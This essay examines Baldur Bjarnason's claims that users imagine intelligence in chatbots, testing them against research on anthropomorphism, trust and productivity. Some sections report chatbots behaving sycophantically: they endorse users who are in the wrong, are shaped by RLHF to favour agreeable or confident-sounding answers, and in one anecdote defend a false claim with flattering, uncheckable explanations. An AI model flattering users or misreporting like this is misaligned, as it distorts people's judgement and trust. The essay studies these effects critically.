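# Baldur Bjarnason on anthropomorphism and why people overestimate generative AI

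## How readers come to see a mind in generated text

Baldur Bjarnason is an Icelandic web developer, software consultant and writer who argues that the intelligence people find in systems like ChatGPT comes largely from the people themselves. He studied interactive media in the United Kingdom, and he recalls in *Lessons in interactivity* that his PhD was partly about how interactive fiction might grow out of ebooks. His book *The Intelligence Illusion*, which he self-published in April 2023, is a guide for businesses to the risks of generative AI. In *Interview with Baldur Bjarnason on writing, AI and media*, he says the book began with the launch of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests program code. He had hoped machine learning would help programmers with debugging, but what he found when he looked into Copilot and similar tools horrified him.

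Bjarnason prefers the name "generative model" for any system that produces text, images or other media. He writes most about language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A chatbot is a language model trained further and packaged for conversation. Several chatbot companies say they are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could solve every kind of problem about as well as people or better. Bjarnason thinks such claims draw on anthropomorphism, which means reasoning about a non-human thing as if it were a person.

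### Reading without an author

Bjarnason's argument starts with ordinary books. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the bird brains of Silicon Valley*, a May 2023 essay taken from two chapters of the book, he points out that until now nearly everything people read was the work of another mind, so they have come to mistake the writing for the thinking. Printed words are only shapes on a background, and the word "horse" contains nothing of a horse. An author arranges the shapes in the hope of changing a reader's state of mind, but the reader produces that change from memory, experience and imagination. A reader who feels Agatha Christie's presence in *Murder on the Orient Express* has constructed it, because she is not inside the book. Years before ChatGPT, Bjarnason quoted a similar remark by the critic Neil Postman, that literature does not exist on paper, where there are only black marks.

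Bjarnason argues that people read a chatbot's reply with the same skill they use on human writing, and that the skill works just as well when nobody meant anything by the words. Readers fill in the gaps and come to see a thinker behind the sentences. "You are hallucinating intelligence where there is none," he writes, comparing the experience to seeing a face in a power outlet. Fluent prose and an unfailingly confident tone make it easier to imagine that thinker.

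Bjarnason takes part of this explanation from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which also supplies his essay's epigraph. They described a language model as a system that stitches together forms of words according to how those forms tend to combine, without reference to meaning. They argued that if one side of an exchange means nothing, the meaning the other side finds is "an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language". Bjarnason accepts both this description of the model and the claim that the illusion arises in the reader. But he notes that real parrots can solve problems, so he compares the model to a "zombie parrot" instead. The essay's title also draws on the intelligence of birds. They have capable minds structured differently from ours, and he thinks the AI industry wants to have built something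 similar.

Bjarnason draws on the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum for evidence that even a very simple program can lead people to see a mind in its text. Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from 1966, kept up a typed conversation largely by turning the user's sentences into questions. Ten years later, Weizenbaum wrote that short exposure to it had induced "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The people around him knew what ELIZA was and how he had made it, but by Bjarnason's account they still fell for it with an ease that worried Weizenbaum and also worries Bjarnason.

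### Why people take a program for a person

Bjarnason adopts a psychological theory that Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published in 2007. *All Too Human?*, a 2024 review by Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, summarises the theory's central idea as a skewed induction, in which people guess at the inner workings of something unfamiliar from the knowledge that comes to mind most easily, which is knowledge about humans. The wish to make sense of the thing and the wish for company both strengthen this tendency. In *Three factors of AI anthropomorphism*, Bjarnason calls the resulting factors understanding, motivation and sociality, and he thinks a chatbot on a work computer triggers all three.

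Lack of understanding comes first because, as he puts it, people have no cognitive model of a thing that has language but no mind. Everything that ever answered them in sentences was a person. Developmental research offers evidence of how strong this association is. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which infants of 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which "replied" in beeps. When the box later turned to the left or right, the infants followed its "gaze", as they do with people but not with inanimate objects. Taking turns in a conversation was enough to produce this response, even though the box did not look like anything alive.

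Motivation matters because an employee whose firm has installed a chatbot has to get something usable out of a tool that behaves unpredictably. According to the theory, people anthropomorphize a thing more when they are unsure how it works and lack control over it. The workers who most need reliable results therefore have the strongest reason to think of the chatbot in the only way that seems to fit, as a colleague who needs careful handling.

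Bjarnason is most original when he applies the need for company to office work. He says most people spend their working day isolated, with small pockets of social contact. Much of that contact is now typed, so an employee reads messages from a colleague and a chatbot in the same kind of window. Akbulut and colleagues likewise treat the chat interface, the "typing" icon and emojis as cues to human-likeness. They also cite a 2013 experiment in which people saw vaguely humanoid robots as markedly more human-like after researchers made them more aware of their loneliness. However, Bjarnason gives no figures for how lonely office work is, and his description would not fit someone who spends the day in meetings.

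Bjarnason thinks that knowing a system is a machine doesn't stop people from seeing a mind in it: "Knowledge doesn't protect you, only an internalised, effective cognitive model." Other research supports the first half of that claim. In *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, Reinecke describes Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's 1944 experiment, in which people watched simple shapes move around a screen and wrote down what happened. All but one described the shapes as creatures that chased, fought or tried to escape. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs and intentions to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems have none.

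The second half, the protective model, has less support. Bjarnason suggests picturing language models as water running down channels that human culture has cut over centuries. Reinecke and colleagues propose something more like a vaccination, in which a teacher explains how chatbots go wrong and then shows the class a generated analysis of *Hamlet* that discusses a scene Shakespeare never wrote. They offer this as an idea for research and report no trial of it.

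### What talk of AGI adds

Bjarnason calls AGI a myth, one that "supercharges" anthropomorphism. In his account, people who lack a good model of a chatbot make do with thinking of it as a person. If they then hear that it is an early form of general intelligence, they feel free to stop looking for a better model, because thinking of it as a person now seems right.

A virtual reality experiment makes the mechanism plausible. In a 2019 study described by Reinecke and colleagues, Marc Andersen and colleagues sent participants through a simulated forest to detect other beings, after telling them that the chance of meeting one was either 5% or 95%. The forest was always empty. Participants reported more beings in mist than in clear air, but their expectations had the largest effect, and those who expected to meet a being reported more of them. Reinecke and colleagues apply this to Blake Lemoine,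 the Google engineer who became convinced that the language model LaMDA was sentient and asked it questions that assumed it was. Applying the result to chatbots is an analogy, though, because Andersen's participants were looking for figures among trees, and the experiment did not measure whether belief in AGI changes how a person judges generated text.

Vocabulary can also lead readers to see a mind in generated text. The usual word for a chatbot's false statements is "hallucination", but United Nations University objects that a person who hallucinates has a sensory experience of something absent, while a language model perceives nothing. The word therefore implies that the system normally sees the world and has had a lapse. Tech Policy Press, in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, makes the same complaint about "reasoning" and "intelligence", and blames companies for choosing the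 terms and the media for accepting them. These writers object more strongly than Bjarnason does. He applies "hallucinating" to the reader instead, and he uses "fabricate" in a chapter title in his second edition. But the book's finale still lists "hallucinations" among the faults of chatbots, and "fabricate" also suggests a mind, since people who fabricate usually do so intentionally.

### Trust under test

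Within a few lines at the end of *The Intelligence Illusion*, Bjarnason moves from people's conviction that models reason, to their urge to treat models as experts, to the prediction that users will feel more confident in worse work. The last step also relies on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. The argument involves at least three claims: that people anthropomorphise chatbots, that doing so makes them overrate the output, and that the model has no intelligence to rate. Each could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

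There is good evidence that people anthropomorphise chatbots. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries talk in their own languages for about four minutes with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants knew it was a chatbot, yet almost 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, 90% rated it intelligent and 75% rated it conscious.

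The figure for consciousness needs care, because a rating scale may draw out a belief that hardly anyone would volunteer. When the researchers asked participants to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. More participants mentioned the flow of the conversation (32.1%), the chatbot's grasp of their point of view (24.4%) and the speed of its replies (22.5%). For most users, "delusion" seems too strong a word, and something closer to a habit of politeness would fit these answers better.

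It is less clear whether anthropomorphism produces misplaced trust, and the same team obtained a result that goes against Bjarnason. In their second experiment, 2,400 people in six countries each talked with one of four versions of the chatbot. The researchers varied its presentation (a human name and emoji, informal wording, uneven reply times) and its sociability (warmth, empathy, follow-up questions). The version with both sets of features scored about 0.39 of a point higher for human-likeness, on a five-point scale, than the version with neither. Ratings of its intelligence and competence did not differ significantly. Participants then played a trust game with real stakes, in which they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The amounts entrusted to the most and least humanlike versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations, and a further test ruled out a difference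 as large as a fifth of a standard deviation. Participants did send the humanlike version more messages. In exploratory comparisons by country, Brazilian participants reported more trust in a more humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less in one of the humanlike versions.

This result counts heavily against the simple idea that people trust a friendlier chatbot more, but it is weaker evidence against Bjarnason's account. The experiment varied the chatbot's presentation, while all four versions wrote the fluent, responsive prose that he thinks mainly causes the illusion. The conversations were also about everyday subjects such as food, and handing over points in a game is very different from deciding whether to check a generated contract. The experiment did not test professional settings, where Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, also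 sees the problem spreading.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested reliance on answers more directly in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They asked 410 US adults 40 questions each about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they showed participants a choice attributed to ChatGPT and let them change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers. When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched 58% of the time. They separately rated how capable ChatGPT was of each of 20 mental states.

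Participants who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence (memory, reasoning, planning) took its advice more often, while those who credited it with feelings took it slightly less often. The correlation between attributing consciousness to ChatGPT and taking its advice was −0.10, and the data were about fifty times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. On average, participants scored ChatGPT at 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience, the dimension that covers emotions. Reliance on ChatGPT therefore rose with attributions of intelligence, the quality named in Bjarnason's title, but apparently not with the fuller anthropomorphism that includes an inner life.

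Two further details of this experiment support his view. Participants who happened to receive more accurate advice were no more willing to accept it, and acceptance did not decline over the 40 questions, though participants saw no running score that would have exposed bad advice. But the researchers measured beliefs about ChatGPT and did not manipulate them. A person may call ChatGPT intelligent because it has given good answers before, and take its advice for the same reason, without ever treating it as a person.

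Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's apparent qualities in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. Their analysis covers 115 people from the Los Angeles area, with an average age of about 21, who each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the chatbot's instructions set its warmth and competence at minimal, medium or maximal. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, while competence had no significant effect on those ratings. Competence had the larger effect on trust, raising it by 2.3 points, compared with 0.6 for warmth.

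This gives Bjarnason a little support, since a warm manner led users to trust the chatbot somewhat more than its content justified. But the result fits poorly with the finale's claim that users greet even "the most inane pablum" with awe, because these users marked down an incompetent chatbot far more than a cold one. The experiment doesn't show whether they were responding to good answers or to answers that merely sounded good, because it recorded their opinions of the chatbot and set them no task in which misplaced trust would show up as a mistake.

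Experiments on users cannot settle whether language models have minds. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) treats whether people are right to attribute mental states to these models as one of the central open problems of cognitive science. Bjarnason's argument about reading does not settle it either, although he often writes as if it did. His claim that readers supply the mind they sense in a text is as true of Agatha Christie's novels as of ChatGPT's replies, and Christie did think. If the words contain no thoughts in either case, they cannot show whether a thinker produced them. He therefore needs a separate premise, that a language model works by correlation and cannot reason, and he has to support it with evidence about models.

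Bjarnason's practical warning holds whether or not the model reasons. An accountant who accepts a wrong total from a chatbot has overrated it in either case, and checking the total would show this.

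## The comparison between chatbots and psychics

In July 2023 Bjarnason published "The LLMentalist Effect", an essay arguing that chatbots convince people of their intelligence the same way psychics convince people of their powers. In *'The LLMentalist Effect', and other links*, the post announcing it, he says he worked on the essay for months and kept deciding that the idea was "too dumb to be true". He had explained in his book why readers sense a mind behind any fluent text, and in the essay he tries to explain why some users are certain after a long conversation that the program has understood them personally.

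### The psychic's technique

In cold reading, psychics make statements that are statistically likely to be true and present them as specific knowledge. This works because of subjective validation, the tendency to judge a statement accurate because it feels personally relevant. The best-known examples are Forer or Barnum statements, such as "you tend to be hard on yourself", which nearly everyone accepts as a description of their own character.

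Bjarnason lists several other tricks. A statistical guess, such as telling people that they have or once had a scar on the left knee, sounds precise but is true of many people. A vanishing negative is a negative question that lets the psychic claim to have been right whatever the answer. If the psychic asks "You don't play the piano?", they can respond to a "no" with "I didn't think so" and to a "yes" with "I thought as much". In shotgunning, the psychic makes many statements in quick succession, and the listener remembers the one that was right.

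Bjarnason got the connection to chatbots from the blogger Terence Eden. In *How much of AI's recent success is due to the Forer Effect?*, Eden (2023) discussed a description of the journalist Martin Bryant that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had generated. He asked readers to reread its second paragraph as if it were about them. According to that paragraph, Bryant sometimes makes unfair assumptions and could be more open-minded, which is true of almost anyone. Bjarnason linked to the post on 26 February 2023, commenting that the connection "seems obvious in hindsight". By 26 May, he was suggesting that the whole AI bubble might rest on "the accidental automation of a carnival psychic con".

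Eden's example is less clear-cut than this suggests. The first paragraph of the same description mentioned that Bryant had tweeted about aliens invading Earth, and Eden called that paragraph a reasonably good summary. No cold reader could have guessed the tweet. That detail is more like what a psychic learns when staff look up the audience on social media before a show, a method that depends on the information being correct.

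### From the audience to the believer

Bjarnason compares a psychic's performance to a chatbot conversation in six parallel stages, starting with the audience. Few sceptics buy tickets to see a psychic, and he argues that people who doubt chatbots likewise seldom use them, which leaves mostly enthusiasts. The second stage sets the scene. A psychic's audience already "knows" that spirits can be hard to hear, so it forgives mistakes. Chatbot users have heard that the technology is still at an early stage and that models "hallucinate", and Bjarnason thinks this leads them to excuse errors in the same way.

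A psychic finds a mark by making a statement to one part of the room and watching for a reaction. Chatbot users come forward themselves by typing a prompt. Bjarnason thinks most of them take the answer, or reword the prompt until they get what they want, and leave unaffected. He is concerned about the people who start to converse. A psychic tests the mark with a burst of questions, but chatbot users test themselves by asking the questions and judging whether the replies are impressive. He says these replies seem to fit the user's exact situation but are only plausible continuations of that kind of text.

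Convinced users enter what Bjarnason calls the subjective validation loop. They ask more questions, find each reply apt, and put more and more effort into making sense of the replies. In the last stage, the psychic's client goes home talking about the psychic's uncanny powers, and the chatbot user says that the program can think. Bjarnason was struck that both spoke with the same mixture of awe, disbelief and dread.

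Bjarnason says that intelligence does not protect people from being fooled by a psychic. People who think they are too clever to be fooled try to work out how the psychic knew, and use their intelligence to invent explanations for a power that does not exist. Someone with a humbler view of their own intelligence is more likely to call it a neat trick and move on.

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*. They had 238 people fill in questionnaires about astrology and personality and play a simulated investment game. Each participant then read predictions about their own future investing, which supposedly came from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology but were all invented by the researchers. In their statistical model, favourable AI predictions had a baseline validity rating of 5.1 out of 7, and astrology scored 0.66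 points lower. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, whatever their source. Participants who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones, and a combined measure of how reflectively people think had no significant effect on how valid they found the predictions.

The result supports Bjarnason's view that clever people are not immune, but it does not show that they are more susceptible than other people, which he also suggests. Every prediction was about the participant, as in a psychic reading, so the result may not apply to someone who asks a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet formula. That person is not looking for a description of themselves in the answer, and can test whether the formula works.

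### How training could reward the right tone

Bjarnason thinks chatbots acquired the psychic's technique through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to turn a raw language model into a chatbot. The model first generates several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. The company uses the rankings to train a second program, the reward model, which scores new answers by predicting how people would rank them. The company then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, while keeping it fairly close to its original state.

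Raters rank whole answers rather than correcting particular mistakes. Bjarnason adds that most raters are low-paid, seldom know the subject and have no time to check facts. He infers that they rank almost entirely by tone and sentence structure, so the reward model learns to favour answers that sound accurate. In his view, RLHF therefore optimises chatbots for Forer statements, shotgunning, vanishing negatives and statistical guesses.

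In 2023 Bjarnason was sure that the technology industry had created this clever illusion by accident, because it was not good enough at software to have done so on purpose. He later accused companies of designing for it. He compared the industry's engineers to an astrologer whose clients found his readings amazingly accurate. The astrologer believed in them too, until he realised that he had made a mistake in casting a horoscope that a client had praised.

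*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) provides direct evidence that tone affects raters. Researchers instructed models to answer more or less assertively, then compared the errors crowdworkers found with those experts found. The crowdworkers missed errors overall and were less likely to spot factual mistakes and inconsistencies in assertive answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites other studies in which raters favoured longer answers and answers that agreed with the user.

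Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when such preferences change a model's behaviour. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score from the reward model and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

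Suppose that a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and that a reward model always scores agreeing answers one point higher than corrections. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, raising the rate to 54%. If corrections score one point higher instead, the rate falls to about 14%.

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

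Bjarnason was therefore right that human feedback can teach a model to please at the expense of truth, and he said so early. But these reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, which we would not expect if raters judged almost entirely by tone. The questions also had answers that a rater could look up, which is rarely possible when someone asks whether they treated a friend badly.

### The argument and its premises

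Bjarnason argues that the intelligence people see in language models is an illusion in the user's mind. His premises are that the models have no mechanism for reasoning, that users still report that the models are intelligent, and that a known bias explains such reports.

Users do report that chatbots seem intelligent, as 90% of participants did in the ten-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. But they are no longer only the enthusiasts of Bjarnason's first stage. OpenAI said in its "DevDay 2026 Recap" that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. So many users will include people whose teacher or employer told them to use a chatbot, so his theory, which relies on eager believers, explains less than it did in 2023.

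*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that pleasing replies distort people's judgement. The researchers tested 11 models and found that the replies endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the replies sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

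The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Those whose actions were endorsed rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations and one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, they also reported 6 to 8% more trust in the sycophantic chatbot's capability. Participants often described this chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

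This is close to what Bjarnason's theory predicts, because agreeing with someone about a quarrel doesn't demonstrate ability, yet it raised people's opinion of the chatbot's ability. But trust rose by less than half a point on a seven-point scale, so flattery added only a little to an opinion that people had mostly formed for other reasons. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from participants giving lower ratings to a chatbot that had criticised them. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) also links sycophancy to the Forer effect, and warns that an AI assistant's praise for a physician's choices could unduly influence medical decisions.

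One result goes against Bjarnason's emphasis on tone. Cheng and colleagues found that telling participants they were right changed how they judged the quarrel, but giving the same verdict in a warm, human-like style rather than a neutral, machine-like one made no significant difference. Telling participants that a person had written the reply made no difference either.

### Whether models can reason

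Bjarnason supports the first premise, that models cannot reason, in his essay on bird brains, where he describes a language model as a fixed record of correlations between tokens. He says that with enough text, such a record can reproduce the appearance of earlier reasoning, but the imitation fails when someone rewords the question. His footnotes cite several papers on this weakness, including *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT* (Myeongjun Jang and Thomas Lukasiewicz, March 2023).

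He also compares ChatGPT with the bumblebee, which has around half a million neurons but can solve puzzles and teach other bees to solve them. By his reckoning, ChatGPT running on GPT-4 is "easily a million times more complex", yet small changes to a problem defeat ChatGPT but not the bee. He concludes that reasoning comes from how an animal is built as a whole, including its hormones and body, and does not simply emerge once a network gets large enough.

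Neither the bumblebee nor the failures of 2023 show that an artificial network can never reason. The bumblebee shows that reasoning needs very few neurons, and the failures showed that a huge network could still reason badly. Bjarnason's example of birds suggests that an artificial network could reason, since he admires them for matching mammals even though their brains are structured differently. He also counts each of a model's parameters as a neuron, when a parameter is closer to a single connection between neurons. The papers on rewording tested ChatGPT in its first months, or even older models, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

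Those models have produced results that do not depend on a generous reader. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed that month in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The question had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. The work needed to calculate a determinant grows fairly slowly with the size of the grid (no faster than some fixed power of it). The proofs establish that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent with work that grows that slowly. Both proofs come with a version for Lean, a program that checks each step against fixed logical rules.

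A cold reading depends on a listener who will make a vague statement fit, and Lean doesn't do this. It rejects any proof with a gap, however confident the wording, and a text generic enough to suit any theorem would prove none of them. When Bjarnason announced the essay, he said the actual intelligence of chatbots was about that of a random number generator, but a random number generator would never have found these proofs in any realistic amount of time.

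Bjarnason could answer that a correct proof does not show that the model understood it, and that a system might produce one by recombining human work until something passes the check. That may be so, and the proofs do not settle whether a model has a mind. But a system that can solve a problem that defeated specialists for more than four decades has some mechanism that serves the function of reasoning, whether or not we call it that.

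Training can also reward correct answers directly. Shapira and colleagues contrast human rankings with rewards from automatic checks, such as running generated code against tests or checking a proof with a proof checker. A confident tone does not increase these rewards. But automatic checks work only where a computer can verify the answer, so Bjarnason's account of RLHF still fits personal advice much better than it fits mathematics or programming.

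### A new kind of mind or an illusion

Bjarnason allows only two explanations for what users experience. Either the industry has accidentally created a new kind of mind on unknown principles, or the intelligence is in the user's head. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, endorsed the essay the following year in *LLMs aren’t very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, calling it "Both damning and correct". Marcus had long wondered why people took the models seriously despite their blunders, and he found an answer in the comparison with psychics, though he added no new evidence for it.

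In *A psychic’s con*, Ranum (2025), a computer security researcher with a degree in psychology, suggests that Bjarnason left out the obvious possibility that engineers deliberately simulated parts of human thinking well enough for the result to seem lifelike. He objects that Bjarnason rules out intelligence without defining it. He also thinks Bjarnason mistakes the component that generates plausible text for the whole system, which he likens to judging a stroke patient's intelligence by whether the brain's language area still works.

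Ranum is right that this is a false choice. Users can overrate a capable system, just as investors can overrate a competent fund manager. The research on sycophancy is therefore compatible with the computer-checked proofs.

Ranum points to how specific ChatGPT's answers are. He was polishing a Japanese blade and getting terrible results. ChatGPT explained that tamahagane, the traditional steel, needs very different stones from the modern steel he had learned on, and listed suitable ones for the next step. A human expert confirmed the point about the steel the next day, and the pattern along the edge of the blade later came out vividly. Bjarnason distrusts this kind of evidence, because it is one user's story of his own success, but the wrong stones would have left marks on the blade whatever Ranum believed about the advice.

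Another of Ranum's tests weakens his argument. He had ChatGPT generate a description of him and called it "brutal. And true", which is what a satisfied client might say of a psychic's reading. One of his readers, who had practised cold reading himself, reported a stranger case in the comments. An AI chatbot had produced a picture of a dragon facing left, along with text insisting that it faced right. When the reader demanded an explanation, the chatbot generated praise for his question and a long account of why image generators fail to follow instructions. He accepted the account, although he had no way to check any of it.

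## Why Bjarnason distrusts users' own reports

Ranum judged ChatGPT's advice by how it affected his blade. Most people who use a chatbot at work judge it similarly, by trying it for a while and seeing whether it helps. Bjarnason calls this self-experimentation, and he thinks it tells people almost nothing about whether a generative model benefits them. He developed part of the argument in 2023, while writing about programmers.

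### Accepting the first suggestion that runs

Bjarnason has higher hopes for language models in programming than in most other uses. In *AI code copilots are backwards-facing tools in a novelty-seeking industry*, a chapter of his 2023 book, he says their potential there is obvious to "even the most ardent critic", meaning himself. Code has a regular structure, and an invented command should cause an error as soon as the program runs. But he thought two biases made the coding assistants of the time seem ready to their users when they weren't.

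Automation bias, or trusting a machine over oneself, leads people to check its output less. Bjarnason says that people given an aid meant to help them think less will think less. He cites research on pilots who trusted the autopilot over their own judgment, with catastrophic results. Anchoring bias is the tendency to judge everything against the first thing one sees, as shoppers do with the first price. When an editor completes code as a programmer types, the programmer judges later options against its first suggestion.

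Bjarnason concludes that programmers will very probably accept the first suggestion that doesn't cause an error. Such code can still be insecure. The tool therefore has to write better code than the programmer would, because people miss bugs in unfamiliar code that they would have noticed while typing it themselves. Suppose a programmer finds six of the ten bugs in her own draft, leaving four. If she finds only 40% of the bugs in generated code, a generated draft with ten bugs leaves six. The tool would have to produce fewer than seven to leave her no worse off. Bjarnason doubts that a system trained on "mountains of average code" could do this.

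Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched 14 developers, half of them students, work on their own projects for an hour each with AI tools of their choice. One developer behaved almost exactly as Bjarnason predicted. He wanted a dashboard but "did not want to deal with HTML", so he asked ChatGPT for a version written entirely in Python and pasted it in without reading it. When it failed, he switched to another chatbot and kept pasting until a version ran without errors, about seven minutes later.

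The researchers labelled every action in the recordings and found at least one bias in 56.4% of the 808 that involved a language model, compared with about 44% of the other 1,205. But the developers later undid 29.8% of the biased model-related actions and 29.5% of all model-related actions, so the label hardly predicted whether they would undo an action, though an hour may be too short for a hidden flaw to surface. The researchers also saw people treat the tool as human in only 14 actions, sometimes just by typing "please" or "thank you". These programmers seem to have trusted the tools too readily without often thinking of them as people, which suggests that automation bias depends little on anthropomorphism.

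### The comparison with homeopathy

In his June 2025 essay "Trusting your own judgement on 'AI' is a huge risk", Bjarnason extended his distrust from coding assistants to everyone's experience of AI. The essay drew more replies than he could handle. In his follow-up, *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do*, he sums up the 3,600-word essay in four points.

Bjarnason says self-experimentation fails because chatbots trigger several biases at once, including subjective validation, and because their results vary so much from one use to the next. He dismisses most research on software and productivity as marketing, and says few people in the industry have the training to tell a sound study from a poor one. He also argues that so many universities, governments and firms have committed themselves to AI during the current bubble that nobody can tell how far this has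 influenced any given study, so "we have to assume it affects all of them". People who half-understand a technology settle their opinion by asking colleagues and experts, but he thinks those colleagues and experts are almost certainly wrong or biased about generative AI.

Together, Bjarnason says, these produce "effectively a homeopathic superstition". Homeopaths often dilute a remedy until none of the original substance is left. A patient with a cold takes one, gets better and credits the remedy, although the cold would have passed anyway. Watching the symptoms more carefully wouldn't correct the mistake, because the patient can't see how the same cold would have gone without the remedy. Someone who finishes a report with a chatbot's help likewise can't see how long that report would have taken without it.

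Bjarnason also compares generative models to pharmaceuticals, which supports his argument better than the comparison to homeopathy. Calling something homeopathy assumes that it doesn't work, which is the question at issue. A real drug may help most patients and seriously harm a few, and no single patient can learn either fact by taking it.

Bjarnason's point about the bubble would rule out too much evidence. If we have to assume that bias affects every study, we can't rely on those that find AI useless either, and he would have no way of learning that he was wrong. The assumption also looks too strong, because a month after the essay, researchers who study AI for a living published a result that hardly anyone in the field had expected.

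### The METR trial of 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The trial's 16 programmers had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect. They listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

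The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Experts did no better. Economists had forecast a 39% cut and machine learning researchers a 38% cut.

The researchers took the working times from the programmers' own reports, so the trial doesn't show that self-reports are worthless. The programmers were also fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones; their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which nobody can observe on a single task. The coin toss let the researchers estimate that difference by comparing many tasks done with AI to many done without it.

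The programmers overrated the tool as a whole even though they distrusted its individual suggestions, so automation bias explains less of this result than one might expect. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. In the screen recordings, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible.

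Becker and colleagues warned against generalising, since programmers who know a huge codebase very well have less to gain from AI than newcomers do. But Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found that ordinary people make a similar error about small jobs. They ran three experiments with 2,691 participants, using tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. In one, people predicted that a chatbot would save an average of 55.7 seconds per task. Among others who did the tasks, it saved 7.5 seconds, a saving that was not statistically significant. On the easier tasks, people took 10 seconds longer with the chatbot, partly because writing a prompt took longer than doing the sum.

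Participants in this experiment did find the work easier with a chatbot, rating the effort 1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 without one. People may be mistaking ease for speed. Some of METR's programmers also said that working with AI took less effort.

Trying the chatbot did not correct the illusion. In the third experiment, Yu and colleagues had people do two tasks either with a chatbot or alone, then let them choose whether to use it for two easy tasks. Those who had used the chatbot chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others. They were also less likely to agree that the tasks would be quicker to do alone. This is good evidence for Bjarnason's view of self-experimentation, although it comes from a single session and tasks that hardly anyone needs help with.

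### What changed after 2025

The slowdown was measured with the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial that August with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By then, many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code, which carry out whole tasks by themselves. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, but both estimates are uncertain enough to allow for a slowdown of up to 9%.

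METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for that reason. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20, because the coin toss might force him to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

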